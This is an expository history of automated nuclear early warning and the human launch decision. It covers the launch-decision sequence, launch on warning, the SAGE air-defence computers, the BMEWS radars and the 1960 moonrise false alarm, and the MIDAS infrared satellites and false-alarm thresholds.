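# Automated Nuclear Early Warning and Communications, and the Human Launch Decision

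## The steps from an enemy launch to a launch order

Nuclear early warning means using radar or satellites to detect an attack after launch and before impact. It is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, computers, links and procedures that connect a country's leaders to its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress, cites estimates that the American NC3 network has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Together these systems must detect and assess an attack, let leaders plan and confer, and carry the president's orders to bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, and they must keep working while warheads are landing.

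Since the 1950s the nuclear powers have automated much of their early warning and communications. Satellites and radars watch for launches, computers combine their reports, and coded messages carry orders to the crews. A person still decides whether to launch, but ballistic missiles travel so fast that there is little time to decide.

### Missiles and flight times

A ballistic missile burns its rocket motors for the first few minutes and then coasts through space towards its target. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land and takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. The United States keeps its ICBMs in silos, hardened underground tubes whose locations any adversary knows.

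A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) can arrive much sooner, because the submarine can come close to the coast before firing. *MX Missile Basing*, a 1981 Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, estimated flight times of 5 to 10 minutes to coastal targets such as Washington and 8 to 15 minutes to the central United States, assuming Soviet submarines were already stationed close to the U.S. coast. The Congressional Research Service gives a rougher figure of about half an ICBM's flight time.

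The flight could in theory be even shorter if the missile followed a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter than usual. Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated the effects on flight time, heating and accuracy in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*. They found that existing American and former Soviet missiles could attack bomber bases this way at ranges up to about 2,000 kilometres, in roughly the time that bombers need to escape or ICBMs need to launch. Hitting hardened targets such as silos would have required a warhead that could manoeuvre on the way down. In *Depressed Trajectories* (1982), the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would more probably move a few submarines closer and fire on standard trajectories, which would save less time. Both may be right, because the CIA was judging Soviet intentions rather than what the missiles could do.

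### Six steps

An American launch in response to an enemy launch involves six steps: detection, attack assessment, informing the leader, the decision, sending the order, and launch by the crews. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), written by a former ICBM launch officer, describes this sequence for a warning of incoming Russian missiles and is the most complete short public description.

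An infrared satellite detects the hot plume of a rising missile and sends the report straight to several command posts, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which handles warning, and US Strategic Command, which commands the nuclear forces. The satellites can count the launches and identify their approximate origin. Ground radars pick up the missiles later, in mid-flight, and give a much better estimate of where they will land. Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles, fired from submarines off the American coast, to reach their targets undetected.

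In attack assessment, human analysts use those data to judge whether the warning is real, how large the attack is and where it is heading. They also weigh things no sensor measures, such as the state of international relations that day. They count an attack as real only if two sensors that use different physics, typically infrared and radar, agree. The Pentagon calls this rule dual phenomenology. In Blair's account, the warning teams have to state their confidence that missiles threaten North America as none, medium or high.

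After the threat is assessed, the president is informed through a warning conference, a formal call among command posts. The call can expand to include more senior people as the evidence gets stronger. Many of these calls end without the president joining. If the president does join, this step is complete once he or she has heard both the threat and the possible responses.

The decision takes in that briefing and puts out a choice, either one of the prepared options or no launch for now.

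Once a command post has confirmed that the voice is the president's, it sends the president's choice as an emergency action message, the short coded order that tells nuclear crews to act. Blair gave its length as half a tweet. The message contains the launch time, the chosen option, the codes that unlock the weapons and further codes that prove the message is genuine.

When the crews receive the message, they compare its codes with ones they already hold, set the targets, unlock the missiles and transmit the signals that launch them. The launch cannot be reversed after that. A president can change course before giving the order, but Lewis points out in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that no one can countermand it afterwards if the alarm turns out to be false.

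The steps would overlap more than a list suggests. In Blair's own timeline, the president hears of the attack before the ground radars have confirmed it, so assessment is still under way when the briefing starts. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) object more broadly to the usual sequence in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress required of the Pentagon. They describe leaders going back and forth between working out what is happening and working out what to do about it, and insist that a launch is one possible outcome, not the presumed one. This is a fair correction for a crisis that lasts hours or days. But they concede that going back and forth is easiest when time pressure is low, and half an hour or less leaves room for very little of it. The straight sequence therefore best fits the worst case, which the quick-launch system is designed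 for.

### Why missiles in silos create time pressure

The pressure to respond within a missile's 30-minute flight comes from the possibility of losing weapons by waiting, not from the flight time itself. Chambers and colleagues write that this pressure arises when a country has warning that some of its nuclear forces are under threat, cannot move them to safety, and can fire them before they are destroyed. Silo missiles meet these conditions because their locations are known, they cannot move, and their crews can launch them in minutes.

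The president does not have to rush to launch missiles from a submarine on patrol, because an attacker has no good way of finding it. The missiles will still be there an hour or a day later, which gives the president time to learn what has happened. Bombers are more vulnerable because they can be hit on their airfields, but with enough warning they can take off without committing the president to an attack, since they can turn back. Missiles cannot be recalled, and this difference worried American planners early on. In a declassified study from the years of the "missile gap" scare, National Security Council analysts doubted that American doctrine would ever allow such missiles to be launched on the strength of a warning system alone (National Security Archive, 2019).

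For silo missiles, the time available is the flight time of the attacking ICBMs minus the few minutes the defender's own missiles need to receive the order, launch and get clear of the explosions. All the other steps must fit within that time.

Submarine-launched missiles could also shorten the time available for a decision. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment expected that Soviet SLBMs near the American coast could destroy command bunkers, communications centres and other softer targets early in an attack. It did not expect them to be accurate or numerous enough to be a main threat to the silos. The missiles in the silos might therefore survive for the full half hour while the person entitled to launch them, or the link to that person, survived for only ten minutes. A president who believed the command system was that fragile would have a reason to hurry even if every silo were safe.

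The strength of this pressure in practice is disputed. Chambers and colleagues think it would be slight in nearly all circumstances. If an attack threatened only a small number of ICBMs, hundreds more would remain, along with the submarines and any bombers that had escaped. Only a massive strike with a good chance of destroying the whole silo force would make the choice urgent, and they consider such a strike extremely unlikely. That seems right as an estimate of what an adversary would do, but it is less reassuring about false alarms, because a faulty warning system can display an attack that no adversary would launch.

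Kristensen's *New Report*, which summarised research from 2012, estimated that the United States and Russia together had about 1,800 warheads on missiles ready to launch within a few minutes. Most of the Russian ones are thought to be in silos, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), whereas the United States also has many on submarines at sea. Vulnerable silos are therefore a bigger problem for Russia than for the United States.

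### Launch on warning and riding out an attack

A country that detects incoming missiles can launch on warning, which means firing before the first warhead lands, or ride out the attack, which means waiting until warheads have landed before deciding how to respond.

American documents often use a different phrase, launch under attack, and readers have argued for decades about whether it means something else. During the Cold War the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, gave the two terms the same official definition. Around 1979, their dictionary of military terms defined launch under attack as a launch after "tactical warning" of a nuclear attack on the United States and "prior to first impact".

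Some people who worked with the plans did distinguish between them. Blair told the National Security Archive that certain senior commanders had advance instructions for using nuclear weapons. They had to wait for confirmation of an attack, but would not have waited for evidence of massive destruction. The Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and ICBMs, called this delayed reaction "launch under attack". Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked closely with the Air Force, made a similar distinction in 1975 when they wrote of launching on "attack assessment", meaning better information than satellites alone could give. Russian military experts commonly take launch under attack to mean a still later strike, after nuclear explosions have been confirmed. Chambers and colleagues found the vocabulary so muddled that they wrote "employ before destruction" instead.

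The disagreement is about how much evidence a commander should have before firing. The Joint Chiefs' definition leaves that open and depends only on whether the launch comes before or after the first impact. Its advantage is that anyone can tell whether a launch meets it.

A country that rides out an attack waits to respond until nuclear weapons have exploded on its territory. Waiting gives it certainty that the attack is real, and some time to find out how large the attack was and who was behind it. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that American policy allows the president to do this, that enough forces would survive to strike back, and that nothing requires a president to launch on a warning of incoming missiles. The Biden administration said in 2022 that the United States did not need to rely on launch under attack.

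However, the option to launch on warning can affect how a country runs its nuclear forces even when nobody intends to rely on it. Both the United States and Russia have plans for launching quickly on warning, and the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that these plans are the reason missiles need to be kept on high alert. For the president to have this option, crews must be in place and missiles ready at all hours, and warnings must be able to reach the president within minutes.

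### Automated steps and automatic launch

Machines are involved at nearly every point in this chain, but an automated step is different from an automatic launch. In an automated step, a machine performs part of a process that people can stop, such as relaying a satellite detection without waiting for an operator or recalculating where warheads will fall. An automatic launch would follow from sensor data with no human decision. The Office of Technology Assessment mentioned this idea in 1981 as an extreme example of how a launch-under-attack system might work. In such a system, leaders would decide in advance how to respond to a given type of attack, and the response would be "wired into" the missile system.

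The Union of Concerned Scientists distinguishes a mistaken launch, which a president authorises in response to a false warning, from an accidental launch, which a system error causes without anyone intending it. A fault in an automated step can lead to a mistaken launch only if the people further along the chain believe what they are told. If launch were automatic, no one would be there to question the warning, and a bad enough sensor error would be sufficient to cause a launch.

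In the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, the stated rule is that a person decides whether to launch. The US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons and does not need the agreement of the military or Congress. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States also committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision, which allows automated steps if people remain part of the process. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions that make nuclear use possible, and leaves the decision to the Russian president. Britain and France have no silo missiles to lose in an attack, so they do not need to launch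 on warning. They keep submarines on continuous patrol at lower readiness than the American and Russian forces, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024).

A stated rule does not establish how much the person contributes when the rest of the chain runs at machine speed. One question is which of the six steps was slowest, and whether the human decision ever was. Removing the president from the chain could save only the minutes the president uses, so the speed argument for doing so depends on the answer. The other question is where automation stopped, and what reasons the people who built these systems gave for stopping there.

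## SAGE and the automatic tracking of bombers

The United States first automated part of this chain to defend against bombers. In the 1950s the Air Force built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a network of radars and computers that tracked aircraft approaching North America and guided fighters and anti-aircraft missiles towards them. People doing this work by hand could not keep up, so the designers had to choose which parts to automate.

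### Why plotting by hand failed

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and had bombers that could reach the United States over the Arctic. American radar stations still used Second World War methods. *The SAGE Air Defense System* (Jacobs, 1986), a memoir of the project, describes operators watching aircraft appear as blips of light on a screen and passing reports to neighbouring stations by telephone. Other operators stood on scaffolding behind a large sheet of plexiglass and marked the aircraft on it in grease pencil.

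A bomber flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres a minute, so if its position took a minute to read, report and plot, the mark on the board was 15 kilometres behind the aircraft. A practised crew could allow for this with a handful of aircraft, but hardly with dozens crossing from one station's area into the next. Three of SAGE's designers wrote in the Institute of Radio Engineers' *Proceedings of the Eastern Joint Computer Conference* (1958) that by 1950 the military had recognised that the manual system could handle too few aircraft, was too slow to detect and intercept them, and could coordinate a battle over only a small area.

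George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had reached a similar view after visiting a radar station. The Air Force put him in charge of a committee of eight scientists, which met weekly from January 1950. According to Jacobs, the committee called the existing defences "lame, purblind and idiot-like" in its report. Low-flying bombers worried the committee most, according to the history published by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which the university set up to carry out the committee's ideas. Radar cannot detect aircraft below the horizon, so a bomber could pass under the beams by flying low for only about a tenth of its journey. Many short-range radars placed close together would solve this problem, but they would produce far more reports to combine, so the committee recommended using computers.

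The computer would have to work in real time, meaning fast enough to keep up with the aircraft it was tracking. Manufacturers dismissed Valley as a crackpot when he telephoned to ask for such a machine. MIT was already building one, Whirlwind, which had begun as a flight simulator project for the Navy. In September 1950 an aircraft flew past a radar outside Boston, and a telephone line carried the radar signal to Whirlwind, which displayed the result on its screen.

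The government took three more years to commit to automation. *The Birth of SAGE*, McMullen's official Air Force history, credits the Soviet hydrogen bomb test of August 1953 with ending resistance inside the Eisenhower administration. The National Security Council approved automation that October.

### Following one radar return

SAGE divided the country into sectors. Each sector had a direction centre, a concrete blockhouse that held more than a hundred Air Force operators and an AN/FSQ-7 computer, which Lincoln Laboratory and IBM developed from Whirlwind.

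Processing began at the radar site. As a radar antenna turns, it sends out a rapid series of pulses, and an aircraft returns several echoes in a row from the same distance. A machine called the AN/FST-2 stored the latest echoes on a spinning magnetic drum and counted those at each distance. When the count reached a set threshold, the machine registered the leading edge of a target. When the count fell to a lower threshold, it registered the trailing edge. It took the midpoint between the two edges as the target's bearing.

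The AN/FST-2 then sent the distance and bearing over a telephone line as a digital message. The line carried 1,300 bits a second, enough for up to 50 targets. In heavy traffic a message might wait several seconds, and a bomber flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in four seconds, so each message included the time it had spent waiting. If the wait grew too long, the machine erased the message, because the radar would probably detect the aircraft again on its next sweep.

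At the direction centre, the AN/FSQ-7 converted the reports from all its radars into positions on a single map. It kept a running record of each aircraft's position and velocity, called a track, and tried to match each new report to a track.

A simplified example with round figures shows how matching works. A bomber is flying due south at 900 kilometres an hour and the radar antenna turns once every 12 seconds, so the bomber moves 3 kilometres between sweeps. The first two sweeps place it 300 and then 297 kilometres north of the direction centre, so the computer predicts 294 kilometres for the third. The third report places an aircraft 294.2 kilometres north and 0.4 kilometres east of the centre. This is less than half a kilometre from the prediction, so the computer assigns the report to this track and corrects the track slightly.

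If the bomber had turned sharply east just after the second sweep, it would be 297 kilometres north and 3 kilometres east, more than 4 kilometres from the prediction. A computer that accepted only very close matches would lose it. A computer that accepted any report within 5 kilometres could keep the track, but it might match the track to another bomber nearby. This is why formations that split, merged and crossed were a hard test for automatic tracking.

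The computer refreshed the operators' displays every two and a half seconds. An operator could choose which kinds of track to see, and could point at a track with a light gun, a hand-held light sensor. The gun was used to identify the location of points on the screen, according to the Computer History Museum's *SAGE radar monitors*. The computer drew the points one after another, so it could tell which point the operator meant by when the gun sensed a flash. The operator could then give the computer an instruction about that aircraft without typing its coordinates.

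Operators next had to identify each aircraft, using flight plans and the coded radio replies that friendly aircraft sent, and choose a weapon if it seemed hostile. The computer helped by displaying predicted interception points. In the same example, suppose a fighter is already in the air 210 kilometres south of the bomber and flies towards it at 1,200 kilometres an hour. They approach each other at 35 kilometres a minute and meet after six minutes, when the fighter has flown 120 kilometres and the bomber 90. The radar sweeps past the bomber 30 times in that period. If the bomber changes course, the computer can work out a new meeting point and send the fighter a new heading.

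The guidance could travel by radio straight to the fighter's controls. In one trial, Whirlwind sent steering commands to the autopilot of a B-26, whose pilot sighted the target and let the autopilot finish the interception. The direction centre also steered Bomarc, a long-range anti-aircraft missile, by radio until it was close to the target, and then a radar in the missile's nose took over.

### What the operators kept

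By the late 1950s, machines could detect an aircraft, report it, track it and steer a weapon to it. Everett, Zraket and Benington describe the operators' remaining work in *Sage*, a version of the designers' paper for visitors to the centres. Operators could recognise some patterns faster and more meaningfully than any computer then available, and they relayed information by telephone where an automatic link was impractical or too expensive. Most importantly, they made the tactical judgements, including identifying aircraft and committing weapons.

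SAGE could divide even a small task between an operator and a machine. To measure an aircraft's height, the direction centre sent a request to a radar site, where a machine pointed a second radar at the target and drew a line on a screen at the last known height. The operator had only to judge where the target lay on the screen, turn a wheel until the line passed through it, and press a button. The machine then sent the answer back.

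The designers chose to leave weapon commitment to people. At the 1957 conference where they presented their paper, an engineer from Bell Telephone Laboratories asked whether "semiautomatic" meant that a human ultimately controlled SAGE. Benington replied that in one sense it did, because the system gave operators a clear and current picture to help them make better decisions. The engineer then asked whether the computer could take over these functions if traffic became faster, as with ballistic missiles. Benington answered that SAGE could in theory commit weapons automatically, but that the designers felt this "should primarily remain a human decision" in the first version.

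His reason was that the team had tried to automate existing procedures without also overturning them, and he compared this caution to that of other new users of computers. He did not cite a principle that a machine must never fire a weapon. He added that several groups were studying which parts of SAGE to automate further and which to make more manual.

Leaving the choice to people also added little delay. Lincoln Laboratory scientists concluded in 1952 that a line of radars across the far north could give three to six hours' warning of bombers. SAGE responded within seconds for many tasks and within minutes for others. An officer who took a minute to commit a fighter would use only a small part of that warning time, and could still call the fighter back.

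That officer did not have independent authority to use nuclear weapons. Some of the fighters SAGE guided carried nuclear rockets, and Bomarc could carry a nuclear warhead. In 1956 President Eisenhower gave advance approval for the use of nuclear weapons in air defence, so senior military commanders could release them against attacking bombers under agreed rules without asking the president each time. Using Bomarcs based in Canada also required the Canadian government's consent. Launching ICBMs, by contrast, required a decision by the president.

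### Size, cost and reliability

The planned network shrank during construction. The Air Force's January 1954 plan had 46 direction centres. By the end of 1958 the plan was down to 29, with 7 combat centres to supervise them, according to McMullen. Lincoln Laboratory counts 24 direction centres and 3 combat centres at full deployment. Jacobs gives 23 sectors in 1963, one of them in Canada. The small differences probably depend on whether each source includes centres used for training or support.

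The cost estimates differ much more. The 1954 plan priced the 46 centres at about $1.1 billion. In 1958 the Air Force expected SAGE to cost $2.195 billion through the 1964 budget year. The Computer History Museum (2017) gives $8 billion in 1964 dollars, and *The SAGE Story*, a history by MITRE, the company formed to continue the engineering work, puts the cost above that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The highest figure may include radars and other equipment that the Air Force budgeted separately, so $2 billion is best read as a lower bound. The Air Force first expected to pay more than $200 million a year for telephone lines alone, which astonished the House Appropriations Committee. It later reduced the estimate to $148 million after regulators approved a bulk rate.

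SAGE's computers were reliable, even though each 250-ton AN/FSQ-7 contained tens of thousands of vacuum tubes, which wear out. The Whirlwind team had found that lowering the voltage on a circuit exposed weak tubes before they failed, so maintenance crews could replace them. Each direction centre also had two complete computers. One ran the air defence while the other stood by or underwent maintenance, and the active machine sent the standby its latest data several times a minute. Switching between them took a few seconds. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that both machines were down at the same time for 0.043 percent of the time, or 3.77 hours a year.

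### Mass raids and jamming

Even a reliable computer can fail in battle if there are too many aircraft to track. Lincoln Laboratory tested a small version of SAGE around Cape Cod, using real bombers as the enemy. In eight tests between November 1955 and January 1956, 50 aircraft made mock attacks on Boston and 62 interceptors tried to stop them. Only 24 of the interceptors succeeded, so at least half of the bombers got through.

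Later test raids were harder to track. In early 1956 up to 32 B-47 jet bombers flew in together, some of them less than 300 metres apart, turning and crossing one another's paths. By 1957, with better tracking methods, the laboratory found that the system could guide interceptors well enough to stop almost every bomber, provided the number of interceptions stayed within its capacity. But a mass raid is meant to exceed the defender's capacity. The laboratory was also testing a system it had developed itself, which could follow only 48 tracks.

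The full-size computer, the AN/FSQ-7, also lacked capacity. In 1956 Lincoln Laboratory admitted that it had too little memory to meet its specification. McMullen gives inconsistent accounts of the shortfall, writing in one passage that the computer could not handle the required 100 tracks and in a later one that it could handle 100 when the specification called for 400. The Air Force ordered a memory eight times larger, but the first centres were due to open without it.

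An attacker could also jam the radars by flooding them with radio noise, which hides the echoes from aircraft. Lincoln Laboratory describes the formations and manoeuvres used in the Cape Cod raids but mentions no jamming, so the results are weak evidence of how SAGE would perform against an enemy that used it. Lieutenant General S. R. Mickelsen, who commanded the Army's anti-aircraft forces, warned in 1955 that SAGE would be "dangerously sensitive" to jammed radars and broken communications. He had an interest in saying so, because the Air Force wanted SAGE to assign targets to the Army's missiles, but his warning follows from the design. A battery that waited for SAGE to choose its targets could not keep fighting after losing contact with headquarters, unlike one with its own radar. The Secretary of Defense settled the dispute in 1956 by giving SAGE control of all air defence weapons and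 letting the Army relay the orders through its own control system.

### Overtaken by missiles

The Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, less than nine months before the first SAGE sector opened around New York. A country that could launch a satellite could probably soon build an ICBM. McMullen, in *Command and Control Planning*, a sequel to the official history, gives two reasons why ICBMs undermined SAGE. The system could not detect them, so it could not direct a defence against them. Its blockhouses were also large, conspicuous and easy to destroy, so a handful of missiles could cripple the defence against bombers before any bombers arrived.

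In 1952 General Benjamin Chidlaw, then head of the Air Defense Command, had already recommended redirecting the most ambitious automation plans towards ballistic missiles and using a simpler system against bombers. At the 1957 conference, another questioner asked what would happen if one bomber in a thousand got through and hit a direction centre. Benington replied that neighbouring centres could extend their areas to cover the gap. That was a reasonable answer for one lost centre, but missiles could destroy several at once.

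In 1958 the Air Force tried to save the system by proposing ten protected "Super Combat Centers", nine in the United States and one in Canada. They would use new transistor computers, which were much smaller than the AN/FSQ-7 and could fit underground. The American part of the plan would have added $272 million to the cost of SAGE. After two years of argument, the Air Force cancelled the centres in March 1960, citing limited resources and higher priorities. In May 1961 the Pentagon's research office recommended keeping SAGE only as a "pre-battle system" and spending money on a backup that might survive an attack.

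An official history published by the National Security Archive dates the completion of the basic network to December 1961, when the centre at Sioux City opened. Lincoln Laboratory and Jacobs date full deployment to 1963. By either date, the Air Force was already planning how to fight without SAGE. Detecting missiles required different radars, and later infrared satellites.

### Was it worth building?

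General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in March 1953, before construction began, that a defence stopping 25 percent of attackers was already highly capable. As evidence, he pointed out that Germany had lost only 6 to 8 percent of its bombers in the Battle of Britain. He argued that spending heavily to improve on 25 percent would take money from the bombers that deterred an attack.

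The comparison was a poor one for nuclear war. Losses of that size can stop a conventional bombing campaign because the attacker has to come back night after night, but a nuclear attacker may need only one raid. This weakens the case for air defence. Scientists who met at Lincoln Laboratory in 1952 hoped that a much better system would shoot down 60 to 70 percent of attackers. Even then, 30 to 40 out of every 100 bombers would get through, each able to destroy a city.

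Supporters compared SAGE with the manual system it replaced. Critics of that earlier system, which was taking shape in late 1950, had estimated that it would stop 5 to 30 percent of bombers. General Earle Partridge, who commanded continental air defence, argued in 1956 that even a SAGE with too little memory was a vast improvement on the manual system. McMullen also credits SAGE with making radar surveillance much more efficient. Stopping 60 bombers out of 100 instead of 20 would save a great many lives, even if the attack were still a disaster for the country.

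SAGE's supporters had the stronger argument while bombers were the main threat. By the early 1960s, their argument held only if an enemy sent its bombers before its missiles, which it had no reason to do. SAGE still stayed in service until the 1980s, and its methods spread well beyond air defence. Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, found that the Air Force began nearly two dozen computerised command systems in the late 1950s and that most of them derived in some way from SAGE.

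## Radars and infrared satellites that detect missiles

SAGE's radars searched for aircraft a few hundred kilometres away. An ICBM spends most of its flight far above the atmosphere and travels at up to 7 kilometres a second, so detecting one in time requires different equipment. Its motors burn for three to five minutes, long enough for an infrared sensor on a satellite to detect the exhaust against the earth. Once they stop, the missile gives off little heat, but radar can still track it because it reflects radio waves.

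A satellite usually detects a launch within about a minute, once the missile has climbed above the clouds. A ground radar takes several minutes longer because its beam travels almost straight while the earth curves away beneath it. A beam aimed at the horizon is about 670 kilometres above the ground after travelling 3,000 kilometres, and it passes over anything lower. ICBM motors burn out well below that height, so a radar that far away can detect the missile only while it is coasting.

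### Fifteen minutes from BMEWS

The United States built the radars first. The Air Force proposed three northern sites in June 1955 but shelved the plan because it would cost about $1.3 billion. Funding came within months of Sputnik's launch, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force study. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) began operating at Thule in Greenland in autumn 1960, at Clear in Alaska in 1961 and at Fylingdales in England in 1963.

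The search radars at Thule and Clear had fixed reflectors 50 metres high and 120 metres wide. Each swept two thin, fan-shaped beams across the sky, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. A rising missile crossed the lower beam and then the upper one, which gave the computer two positions and the time between them. For example, 3,000 kilometres from the radar, the beams are about 830 and 990 kilometres above the ground, so a missile climbing at 2 kilometres a second takes 80 seconds to pass between them. Only gravity acts on a coasting missile, so its position and velocity are enough to calculate where it came from and where it will land.

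Planners expected the calculation to forecast the point of impact only to within a radius of 300 miles (about 480 kilometres). That could show that a missile was heading for the central United States, but not whether its target was a silo or a city. A second type of radar, a steerable dish, could track a suspicious object to estimate its path more precisely and help rule out false alarms. NORAD's displays then showed the estimated launch and impact areas, the minutes left until the next impact, and an alarm level.

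BMEWS gave at least 15 minutes' warning. In a letter to Senator John Stennis, Secretary of Defense McNamara (1961) put the warning time at 15 to 25 minutes for the most probable kind of attack. The system covered only the northern approaches, and a missile on a very low or very high path could evade it even there.

Fifteen minutes of warning was most useful to the bombers. The Air Force calculated in 1961 that 14 percent of the Strategic Air Command's force could be airborne with 10 minutes' warning and 66 percent with 14 minutes. Fifteen minutes became the standard for bombers on ground alert, according to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a history that Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues wrote for the Pentagon.

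### The moonrise alarm of October 1960

On 5 October 1960, a few days after Thule began operating, the moon rose in front of its radars and NORAD's display went to alarm level five, the highest level at the time. According to Ray, who gives the fullest account, the radar detected an object in the lower beam and, 20 minutes later, in the upper one. The computer predicted no impacts, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Wainstein and colleagues add that the Strategic Air Command also treated it as false.

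A radar calculates distance from how long an echo takes to return. An echo from a missile 4,500 kilometres away takes 0.03 seconds, while one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent out many more pulses, and if it times the moon's echo from the latest pulse, the moon appears to be within missile range. Few radars had been powerful enough for this to matter. The Pentagon's research office, DDR&E (1961), observed that only a few years earlier engineers had considered a radar echo from the moon remarkable.

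A more dramatic version of the story is widely told. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". The equipment may have displayed that figure, but neither official history mentions it. Both histories describe an alarm that the staff recognised as false, and neither mentions any preparation to retaliate. Thule was also unfinished, as construction of its tracking radar started only that month and the Air Force did not declare the site ready for manual operation until 31 December.

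The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but the moon still caused one. Engineers stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer, but other causes of false alarms soon appeared. Maintenance test equipment and vehicles driving near the reflectors produced electrical interference, which was easy to dismiss because it showed up in only one beam. Satellites and their debris were harder to dismiss because they crossed both beams, at Thule and at Clear. A modification in July 1961 filtered them out. These problems were all simple to fix, but engineers discovered each one only after it had caused a false alarm.

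### Why McNamara refused to deploy MIDAS

The Air Force was already working on a way to detect missiles sooner. In 1955 two RAND researchers, William Kellogg and Sidney Passman, suggested that satellites might detect a missile by its heat. Their idea became the Missile Defense Alarm System (MIDAS). By 1961 the plan was for eight satellites in polar orbits about 3,200 kilometres up. A satellite at that height moves quickly over the earth's surface, so it would take several to keep the Soviet Union in view.

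In August 1962 McNamara told the Air Force to drop its deployment plans and continue MIDAS only as research, partly because of doubts that it would work. A committee under Jack Ruina, head of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, had reported in late 1961 that MIDAS could probably detect liquid-fuelled missiles but might never detect solid-fuelled ones, whose exhaust is dimmer. The committee also thought the design too complicated to be reliable, according to NORAD's summary. Other scientists feared that the sensor would register sunlit clouds as missiles.

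General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's development command, disputed this in a protest letter, *DOD Program Change (4.4.040) on MIDAS (239A)* (Schriever, 1962). He wrote that the Atlas and Titan I missiles gave off at least ten times the radiation the sensor needed, and that the latest flight had found no confusing background from clouds. But for the newer Titan II, which burned a different fuel, he put the radiation at only three times what the sensor needed. If Soviet designers also changed fuels, much of the margin would disappear.

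McNamara also doubted that the extra warning was worth the roughly $1 billion needed to finish and deploy the system. He had told Stennis that MIDAS would at first give only 3 to 5 minutes more warning than BMEWS. According to the National Security Archive, he had also assured Stennis that 15 minutes was enough to assess a warning, hold an emergency conference with the president, send an order, and launch all the alert bombers and some of the ICBMs. Meanwhile, the Air Force was putting its new missiles into hardened silos meant to survive an attack even without warning.

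McNamara's opposition to launch on warning may have mattered too. In an interview long afterwards, Ruina recalled witnessing Schriever tell McNamara that MIDAS would make it possible to launch missiles on warning. McNamara was furious and replied that the United States would never do so while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived. No written version of Schriever's argument has surfaced, but the story is consistent with the decision. If missiles in silos were going to ride out an attack, a few more minutes of warning would mainly help the bombers.

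Schriever argued that an infrared satellite could confirm or contradict a radar warning because it uses different physics and watches from a different place. It could also show which country had launched the missiles. This was a better argument for the satellites than speed, and the same reasoning underlies the later two-sensor rule.

McNamara's caution was reasonable given the evidence in 1962. The sixth MIDAS satellite was lost that December when its rocket exploded. But the seventh, which the Air Force launched on 9 May 1963, detected nine missile launches, according to the U.S. Space Force. They included launches of Minuteman and Polaris missiles, both solid-fuelled, a type that Ruina's committee had thought satellites might never be able to detect. The Pentagon still took until the early 1970s to put a working system into orbit.

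### Sensitivity and false reports

The argument over clouds was about where to set the detection threshold, the signal strength at which a sensor reports a missile. Sunlight, clouds and the sensor's own electronics make the signal fluctuate even when there is no missile. With a higher threshold, the sensor reports fewer of these fluctuations as missiles but also misses more dim missiles.

Suppose a satellite has 2,000 detectors, each taking a reading every ten seconds, which makes about 17 million readings a day. Suppose also that the fluctuations follow a bell curve, and that a dim missile's signal averages six standard deviations above the background (a standard deviation is a measure of the usual size of the fluctuations). The threshold then has these effects:

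| Threshold, in standard deviations | False signals | Chance of detecting the missile in one reading |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 550 a day | 98% |
| 5 | about 5 a day | 84% |
| 6 | about 6 a year | 50% |

With the threshold at 4, requiring the same spot to exceed it twice in a row would reduce false signals from 550 a day to about 6 a year and still detect the dim missile 95 percent of the time. The second check would delay detection by ten seconds. This works only for fluctuations that come and go at random. Sunlit clouds worried the scientists more than electronic noise did because a cloud is still there ten seconds later.

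The over-the-horizon system, called 440-L, had a severe version of this problem. It placed radio transmitters on one side of the Soviet Union and China and receivers on the other. The signals bounced repeatedly between the ground and the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere, and a missile rising through the ionosphere disturbed the signals. In 1966 and 1967 the system detected 198 of 210 Soviet ICBM test launches (94 percent), according to Wainstein and colleagues. It became operational in 1968 and could report a launch within five to seven minutes, well before BMEWS.

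Half of the system's initial reports were false, according to *Talking Paper on Firing on Warning Issue* (Lynn, 1969), a White House briefing for Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. After ten more minutes of processing, 10 percent were still false. By then a real missile would have been in flight for 15 to 17 minutes, and BMEWS would have been about to detect it. The system therefore gave commanders several minutes more warning than BMEWS only if they were willing to act on its initial reports, which were as likely to be false as true.

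Lynn also reported that BMEWS produced 40 to 50 false reports a year, or nearly one a week, and that the new early warning satellite might produce one false alarm a year. Lynn had a reason to stress false alarms, because the paper was meant to help Kissinger persuade newspaper columnists that the United States should not fire its ICBMs on warning. Two senators had suggested that doing so would protect the missiles better than the missile defence President Nixon wanted. The radar figures are still credible, because they were in a top secret paragraph that the columnists were not supposed to see. The satellite figure was only a forecast, since the first of the new satellites had not yet been launched.

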